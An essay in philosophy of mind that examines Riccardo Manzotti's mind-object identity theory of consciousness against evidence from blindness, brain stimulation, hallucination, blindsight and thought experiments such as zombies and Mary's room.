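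People born blind provide a better test, because they have never seen colour. Hurovitz and colleagues (1999) analysed 372 dreams from 15 blind adults, and those blind from birth or very early childhood reported no visual imagery but many tastes, smells and sensations of touch. Bértolo and colleagues (2003) disagreed after ten congenitally blind people drew scenes from their dreams about as well as nine sighted people did. Kerr and Domhoff (2004) replied that people can draw a scene if they know where things are, which blind people learn through touch and movement. That seems right, and in any case the drawings do not show that the dreams contained colour.

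Evidence from stimulating the visual cortex does not depend on interpreting dreams. Sighted people who receive magnetic pulses there often see flashes of light, called phosphenes. Byrne and Manzotti suggest that phosphenes are combinations of flashes seen earlier in life, and so predict that people born blind cannot have them. Ptito and colleagues (2008) applied single pulses across the occipital cortex, the main visual area, in people blind from an early age and in blindfolded sighted people. The sighted group reported only phosphenes, while some of the blind participants, who read Braille, felt touches on their fingers. Those who read more Braille each day tended to have more sites that produced these sensations. In an earlier experiment, Kupers and colleagues (2006) trained people to use a device that turns images into patterns of tingling on the tongue. Afterwards, pulses to the visual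 cortex produced tingling on the tongue in some of the blind participants but in none of the sighted ones.

These results count against the crude idea that each patch of cortex has its own kind of experience, regardless of its history. A more careful brain theorist can accept them, because they would expect a cortex that has processed touch for years to have different connections, and hence different activity, from one that has processed light.

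The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed brains of patients during epilepsy surgery. Penfield and Perot (1963) reported that 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he stimulated experienced scenes, voices or music. One patient seemed to be standing in a doorway at Kenwood High School, and another heard her mother on the telephone inviting an aunt to visit. Penfield thought he had activated a record of past experience. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus (1980) argued that many of the reports looked more like reconstructions than memories. Their argument weakens the comparison with a delayed signal, but it is compatible with the claim that hallucinations recombine familiar things.

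Manzotti identifies an experience with the external object that causes the neural activity, but when Penfield stimulated a patient's brain, the external object acting on it was an electrode. Manzotti therefore needs a reason to identify the experience with the school doorway instead. Byrne and Manzotti favour a model that could provide one. On this model, someone who has seen pigs is always poised to hallucinate them, and current sensory input normally prevents it. An electrode might then merely release an effect that sensory input had been holding back. In support, they point out that hallucinations follow sensory deprivation. Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 healthy people for five days, and 10 of them had visual hallucinations. But the model describes what goes on in the brain, so someone who thinks experience is located in the brain can adopt it unchanged.

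Brain scans of people with Charles Bonnet syndrome fit brain-based theories of consciousness at least as well as they fit Manzotti's. ffytche and colleagues (1998) scanned patients while they hallucinated and found that the location of the activity matched the content of the hallucination. Hallucinations in colour went with activity in a region that responds to colour in ordinary vision, whereas a patient who hallucinated in black and white had activity outside that region. Manzotti can say that the region is one of the conditions for a past colour to be present, as it is for a colour in front of the eyes. The scans therefore do not refute his theory, but the theory would not have predicted where the activity would be.

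### Colours and limbs nobody has met

Some reports do seem to involve new ingredients. Normally nothing looks both reddish and greenish in the same place. Crane and Piantanida (1983) used an eye tracker to hold the border between a red and a green stripe still on the retina, which makes the border fade. Some of their observers then reported a colour that was red and green at once. Hsieh and Tse (2006) also made borders fade, by a different method, and their observers saw only ordinary mixtures. Manzotti responds that any new colours here required special equipment, which may have let people pick out new properties of external things. This answer is reasonable because the stripes were in front of the observers, who were not hallucinating.

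Ramachandran and Hubbard (2001) describe a more awkward case, a synaesthete with defective colour vision who saw colours when he looked at printed numbers. He said that he never saw some of these colours in the world, and he called them "Martian". Ramachandran and Hubbard proposed that the numbers activated the colour region of his cortex directly, bypassing his faulty cones. However, this is one person's report, and he may still have seen the colours faintly in the world. Manzotti could also reply that the printed number really is Martian-coloured relative to this man's unusual body. That would save the theory, but the same reply could be given for any new ingredient in the presence of any object, so no such case could ever fail Manzotti's test.

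Brugger and colleagues (2000) studied a 44-year-old woman who was born without forearms or legs and had felt phantom limbs for as long as she could remember. Magnetic pulses to her sensorimotor cortex produced sensations in the missing hands. She had seen other people's hands and had felt touch and movement elsewhere on her body, so a defender of recombination might explain the phantom as a combination of these experiences. But she had never felt a real finger of her own bend. The defence works only if that feeling is a compound of simpler feelings she had already had, and Manzotti doesn't list which feelings count as elementary. Without such a list, a defender can too easily classify every apparent novelty as a new mixture.

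Manzotti's theory would be clearly refuted if someone who had never responded to colour experienced a colour when surgeons stimulated her cortex, then recognised the same colour after gaining sight. Until she recognised it, she couldn't know that the earlier experience was of colour. A brain theorist could accept this result or its opposite, depending on whether a cortex without visual experience can enter the right state. Manzotti's theory is therefore more open to refutation, which is to its credit. Its success so far supports the claim that the ingredients of experience depend on past contact with the world, which Place could also have accepted.

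### A brain with no past

Philosophers often discuss hallucinations that nobody has had, such as causally matching hallucinations, in which something stimulates the brain exactly as in a real perception but without the usual object. The extreme case is a brain in a vat that receives signals from a computer. If such a brain could experience an apple without ever having had contact with one, the experience could not be identical to any apple.

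Manzotti replies that nobody has ever observed a brain in a vat. Neuroscientists such as Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch say the dreaming brain is conscious while virtually disconnected from its environment, but Manzotti points out that every dreamer has a long history of contact with the world. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are awake but almost completely paralysed, also have such a history.

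Byrne and Manzotti go further and conclude that brain activity alone cannot be sufficient for a hallucination. They say we can conceive of such a hallucination in the same sense that we can conceive of zombies, creatures with healthy brains and no consciousness, and few physicalists think this shows that zombies are possible. They also deny that neuroscience has shown the brain to be sufficient. They suggest that people assume it is because they picture the brain as a video monitor, whose colours depend only on its internal state, whatever the camera is pointing at.

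VandenHombergh, in *Hallucination as Perceptual Synecdoche*, uses the case of a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms in empty space by a quantum fluke. The case does not rest on conceivability alone, because physicists take the possibility seriously enough to worry about it in cosmology. If such a brain formed as an exact duplicate of the nervous system of somebody looking at a muffin, it would have no muffin in its surroundings or its past. VandenHombergh thinks it would probably have the same experience, and that to deny this is "a huge gamble". He also finds past objects, which he attributes to Manzotti among others, far more exotic than his own candidate, something inside the perceiver, such as a cluster of light-sensitive cells that appears to be a muffin.

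However, Alford-Duguid argues in *Hallucination Without Sensible Qualities* that a causally matching hallucination presents neither an object nor a quality such as redness. On his view, seeing the brown of a desk requires being in the right relation to it at the time, and the hallucinator is not. He limits the claim to matching hallucinations, so Byrne and Manzotti's account of the hallucinations people actually have could still be true.

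Manzotti's theory implies that the Boltzmann brain has no experience, because there is no object for the experience to be identical to. VandenHombergh's objection relies on the principle that the same causes have the same effects. But Manzotti identifies experience with the cause of the brain's activity, not with an effect of it, so the principle does not count against him without further argument. His position still has a consequence that is hard to accept. The Boltzmann brain would go through every process that leads a person to judge that she sees a muffin and to try to say so, and on his view nothing in those processes would indicate that the experience was missing.

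## Whether the theory removes the hard problem

Manzotti does not try to explain how brain activity gives rise to experience, because he thinks it doesn't. In his view, philosophers noticed that nothing in the cortex is green like peas, and wrongly concluded that nothing physical could match experience. He thinks they would never have found a gap between experience and matter if they had compared experience with the peas instead of the brain.

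He supports this diagnosis with a dilemma:

1. Physical properties are either hidden from experience or not.
2. If they are hidden, nobody can compare them with the properties we experience, so nobody can know that they differ.
3. If they are not hidden, we experience physical properties, and there is no gap.

Step 2 is too quick. People know about many things they never experience, such as the charge of an electron, by working out what would explain the things they do experience. They can also ask whether a complete physical description of a pea entails that it looks green, without comparing two properties. David Chalmers, who named the hard problem, argues this way. The dilemma works better against people who say flatly that physical things are colourless. Physicists leave colours out of their equations, but that does not show that peas have none.

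The dilemma also causes trouble for Manzotti. He rejects the brain theory because brains are grey and wet, but on his own account a brain is grey only relative to the eyes of whoever looks at it. Bertrand Russell thought that a physiologist who examines a brain learns only about its effects on the physiologist, and that the brain itself might have the qualities its owner experiences. Manzotti can't reply that the physiologist has seen what the brain is like in itself, because he denies that anything has qualities in itself. He can say only that nobody has found a part of the brain that is red relative to anyone's eyes, and Russell would have agreed with that.

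### Aboutness and the single red

Many philosophers since Franz Brentano have thought that what marks out the mental is intentionality, the power to be about something. Manzotti thinks they invented it to bridge a gap that does not exist. Something would have to connect Jacqueline's experience to the apple if the experience were in her head, but not if it is the apple. He adds that nobody has ever observed intentionality in a physical thing. Someone who opens a memory chip finds circuitry, and sees a picture only if the circuit drives a screen or a printer, which is another physical object. Words stand for things only because their users agree that they do. In 2021, Manzotti compared intentionality to the epicycles that Ptolemaic astronomers added to the planets' orbits to keep the earth at the centre.

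This is more convincing for seeing than for thinking, which Manzotti leaves out of the theory. He points out that people born blind can think about colours, and that anyone can think about Atlantis, which never existed. A thought about Atlantis therefore can't be identical with Atlantis, so something else must make it about Atlantis. Manzotti needs such thoughts because he explains illusions as false beliefs about what we perceive, and a belief has to be about something to be false. In *Q&A on the Mind Object Identity hypothesis*, an exchange with readers of a blog, he says that ideas do not exist and that we need only refer to "what those ideas are about". According to Closer To Truth's *Manzotti's Mind-Object Identity ("Spread Mind")*, he and the writer Tim Parks have since extended the framework to language and thought, which they treat as recombined perception. But recombining islands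 and cities is not the same as falsely believing that Atlantis existed. Physicalists gain little by removing aboutness from perception if they still have to explain it for thought.

Manzotti also rejects phenomenal character, or what it is like to have an experience. He says nobody has ever seen a mental red next to a physical one. When Jacqueline describes her experience, she mentions only the red of the apple.

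However, one can believe in phenomenal character without believing in two reds. Thomas Nagel's point was that there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. When Jacqueline opens her eyes, something changes for her, even if the only red involved is the apple's. Manzotti describes this change as the apple coming to exist relative to her body. The phrase "exists relative to her body" then has to convey everything that "looks red to her" used to convey.

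The idea of a single red is attractive partly because we already think of colours as being on the surfaces of things, but we don't think of the pain from a burn as being on the stove. Manzotti suggests that pains and emotions are identical with what the body does, so fear, for example, is the body trying to avoid something while its heart rate changes. He admits to one reader that this answer is "very unsatisfactory". The lack of a better answer is a serious weakness, because pain is a standard example of the hard problem, and inflamed tissue resembles the feeling of pain no more than neurons resemble red.

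### Zombies and Mary

The apple's relation to Jacqueline's body can be described in detail. Its skin reflects mostly long wavelengths, the light affects her cones, signals reach her cortex, and her hand moves towards the apple. This description leaves out how red looks to her, and one can still ask why the arrangement should amount to the redness she sees. Closer To Truth describes Manzotti as relocating the hard problem without answering it on its own terms.

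Manzotti replies that the question assumes that experience is something extra. There is "no conscious apple flashing out somewhere", he says, only the apple. This is a respectable reply. Chemists can give reasons for believing that water is H₂O, but once we accept that it is, we don't ask why H₂O should amount to water. However, defenders of mind-brain identity, such as David Papineau, say much the same about brain states. If they are entitled to this reply, Manzotti can't complain that nobody has explained why changes in membrane potential should be an experience of red. If they aren't, he needs to give a similar explanation for pigments and cones.

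Manzotti would answer that the apple, unlike a neuron, is already red. Whether that helps depends on what its redness is. In 2021, he argued that two sets of properties cannot both cause the same effects, and used this rule to cast doubt on whether cognition is real, since the underlying mechanisms already do everything cognition is supposed to do. By the same rule, the apple's redness is in doubt too, because how its skin reflects light and how Jacqueline's body responds already explain why she reaches for it. If the redness is just this reflecting and responding, the description above was complete, and it included nothing about how red looks. If the redness is something more, it has no effects of its own, and by his rule it does not exist.

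Chalmers illustrates the problem with a zombie world, a physical duplicate of ours in which nobody has any experience. If such a world is possible, the physical facts do not determine whether there is experience, and physicalism is false. Manzotti can allow for a brain without experience, such as the Boltzmann brain, but the zombie world also contains the apple, which on his theory is the experience of the apple. He says that not even God could remove the experience and leave everything else unchanged, because relative physical properties are all there is.

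This follows from his theory, but Place could say the same about brain processes. Saul Kripke argued that an identity theorist must also explain why it seems that the identity could have failed to hold. Manzotti's partial explanation is that people imagine a grey brain and find no red in it. He could add that anyone who imagines the whole scene has already put a red apple in it. But that apple is red relative to the person imagining it, and the question was whether it looks red to Jacqueline's double.

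Readers also asked him about Frank Jackson's Mary, who learns every physical fact about colour in a black and white room and then sees red for the first time. Manzotti replies that knowing is not experiencing, so Mary can know everything about red without having experienced it. Other physicalists give similar replies, and this is a good answer to the charge that physics leaves out a fact. One reader then asked what would happen if someone triggered her red receptors electronically, with nothing red around. Manzotti first pointed to people born blind, but Mary's visual system, unlike theirs, works. When pressed, he seemed to grant that she would see a colour, on the grounds that she "would be a color" in the external world. It is unclear what this colour would belong to. If Mary had never encountered red, she would also be a counterexample to his claim that people experience only ingredients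 they have already encountered.

### Is the apple an experience?

If Jacqueline's experience is the apple, then the apple is Jacqueline's experience, which makes it sound as if a bowl of apples contains experiences. Manzotti answers that the identity holds in only one direction, from experience to the physical world. He compares his view to Smart's, who said that sensations are brain processes but not the reverse.

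The comparison works for general claims. All sensations may be brain processes even though many brain processes, such as those that control breathing, are not sensations. Likewise, all experiences may be objects even though many objects are nobody's experience. But Jacqueline's experience and the apple relative to her body are particular things, so if her experience is identical to that apple, the apple is identical to her experience. Manzotti therefore has to accept that this apple is an experience. It does not follow that the apple feels anything, because something can be an experience without having one, as a headache is.

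Panpsychists hold that consciousness, at least in some simple form, exists throughout nature. Manzotti calls this "dualism on steroids" because he thinks it adds mental properties to everything physical. He says that if panpsychism were true, God could remove all the mental properties and the world would carry on as before. One reader objected that many panpsychists think the physical world is a manifestation of mental properties, so removing them would change everything. Manzotti replied that mental properties can have no effects if they differ from physical ones, but these panpsychists deny that the two differ. Galen Strawson, for example, considers his panpsychism a form of physicalism. Manzotti has distinguished his theory from dualist panpsychism but not from Strawson's.

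Manzotti's case against idealism is stronger. He says the apple depends on a body, which is physical, rather than on a mind, as idealists hold. In a passage quoted in *The urge to downplay the brain*, a blog post about the theory, he says that idealism requires thinkers who have ideas, and that his theory allows neither thinkers nor ideas. But when a reader asked why everything should be an object and not a subject, he answered that the basic stuff of the world must be something that "exists by itself", as matter does. On his own theory, however, no object we are familiar with exists by itself, because each exists relative to another.

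Manzotti also denies that he is a neutral monist, someone who thinks mind and matter are made of the same stuff, which is itself neither mental nor physical. He criticises neutral monists for placing the qualities of experience in the brain. That criticism applies to Russell but not to William James, who held that one piece of "pure experience" can belong both to the history of a room and to the life of someone who sees it, just as one point can lie on two lines. Manzotti similarly says that an object can belong for a time to the bundle that is someone's mind. He calls the shared stuff physical, but since he says it has colours and smells just as we experience them, he is closer to James than he admits.

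### Cameras, thermostats and blindsight

An apple is red relative to a phone's camera, which responds differently to different wavelengths, and a room is warm relative to a thermostat. If experiences are objects that exist relative to a body, one needs a reason to say that Jacqueline has experiences but the phone and thermostat do not. *The urge to downplay the brain* argues that the theory can avoid panpsychism only by making brains, or systems that work like them, crucial. But then the theory is no longer only about objects in relation to each other.

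Manzotti says that there is no threshold. *Q&A on the Mind Object Identity hypothesis* says that a table brings only weights into existence, so its world is "rather dull", while a worm's body brings more into existence, and a human body more still, including things from decades ago. Manzotti denies that the table has experiences, but adds that brains don't have any either, because there are only objects. This is consistent, but it means that a person sees an apple in the same sense in which a table registers the apple's weight, only with more detail. Yet when he argues against Chalmers in 2021, he says that his phone has very fast access to its own memory "without being conscious", which is probably true, but his theory gives him no reason to say it.

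In 2016, Manzotti remarked that no scientist had ruled out machine consciousness or found a necessary link between consciousness and carbon-based molecules. He used this to argue that neuroscientists have not shown that neurons are strictly necessary for consciousness.

Blindsight is a harder test, because it involves a body that does have experiences. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but respond to things there much better than chance. Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a patient, D.B., who could point to lights in his blind area and tell an X from an O there, although he insisted he was guessing. The X affected D.B.'s body and guided his answers. By Manzotti's Eleatic principle, it existed relative to his body, so it should have been part of his experience.

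Manzotti separates consciousness from cognition, so he could say that D.B. experienced the X but could not report it. The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued, for different reasons, that blindsight is degraded conscious vision. But Manzotti would then have to say that people also experience everything else that affects their bodies unnoticed, such as the carbon dioxide in the blood that regulates breathing.

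Manzotti's other option is to be more specific about the body. He told a reader that treating the body as a whole is an oversimplification, and that its parts act like separate bodies. The X might therefore exist relative to D.B.'s midbrain but not relative to the parts of his cortex that matter for experience. To find out which parts matter, Manzotti would have to rely on neuroscientists who compare brain activity with and without reported experience. He would also have to explain why an object becomes an experience by affecting those parts but not by affecting the midbrain, which is the hard problem again, as a problem about the brain.

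### Many objects, one mind

Jacqueline may see an apple, hear the rain and feel her chair all at once. Manzotti says that her body allows these objects to act together, forming a single "super-object", which is her mind. In the last of his fifteen dialogues on consciousness with Parks, he describes a person as all the objects that are "presently active thanks to a particular body". His elder son Giulio is therefore his little brother, his school friends, the jeans he wears too low and his own body, among other things. *The Chimeric Self* (Compiani, 2019) develops this into a theory of the self as a stream of relative objects with no separate owner. David Hume had similarly described the self as a bundle of perceptions.

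Manzotti says that two brothers who grow up among the same things are still different people because each thing is a different object relative to each body. But in the same dialogue he says that people who look at an orange spider together come to be made of the same stuff, which can't be true if the spider is a different object for each of them.

Alex Popescu, a reader of the blog, raised a more basic problem. Nearly everything in the observable universe interacts with other things, so if acting together is enough to make objects into one mind, there should be a single enormous experience. Even in Jacqueline's case, the lamp that lights the apple and the sun that ripened it contribute to what happens in her brain, yet neither is part of what she sees. Manzotti replied that we do not dream of the big bang, so there must be a boundary, and he promised a rule for drawing it. But Popescu was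 asking what in the physical world could determine that boundary. Manzotti hints at an answer when he discusses looking from one star to another, saying that the two experiences belong together because the stars have effects close together in the brain. If so, the brain determines which objects make up a mind, as his opponents would expect.

### Who makes Jack's mouth water?

If people are the objects they experience and not their bodies, it is unclear how they can do anything. Manzotti gives the example of Jack, who salivates when he sees a juicy apple. Strictly speaking, he says, Jack's body salivates, and the apple makes it do so. But the apple is Jack's experience, and Jack is his experience, so Manzotti concludes that Jack makes his own body salivate. He doesn't think the distance between the apple and the mouth is a problem, because a cause can be remote from its effect, as when smoking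 causes a death many years later.

Distance is no obstacle, but salivating is a reflex. Jack might also want the apple and leave it alone because it belongs to someone else. The apple is the same in both cases, so something else must make the difference. Manzotti could point to Jack's past, including whoever taught him not to steal, because past objects can still be active through Jack's body. When Parks asks what made Giulio tell his brother "You're just jealous!" in an argument about the jeans, Manzotti similarly answers that the mass of experience that is Giulio reacts to each new experience. Parks worries that this makes a person "just a bundle of reactions", and Manzotti replies that asking who we are, instead of what we are, is a linguistic trap.

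Mind-brain identity theorists can also say that Jack's choice has earlier causes, so this is not a special problem for Manzotti. But Jack also has to think about how to weigh his hunger against the owner's claim, and Manzotti holds that the body does this thinking. Since he also holds that the body is not Jack, on his view the deciding happens in something other than Jack.
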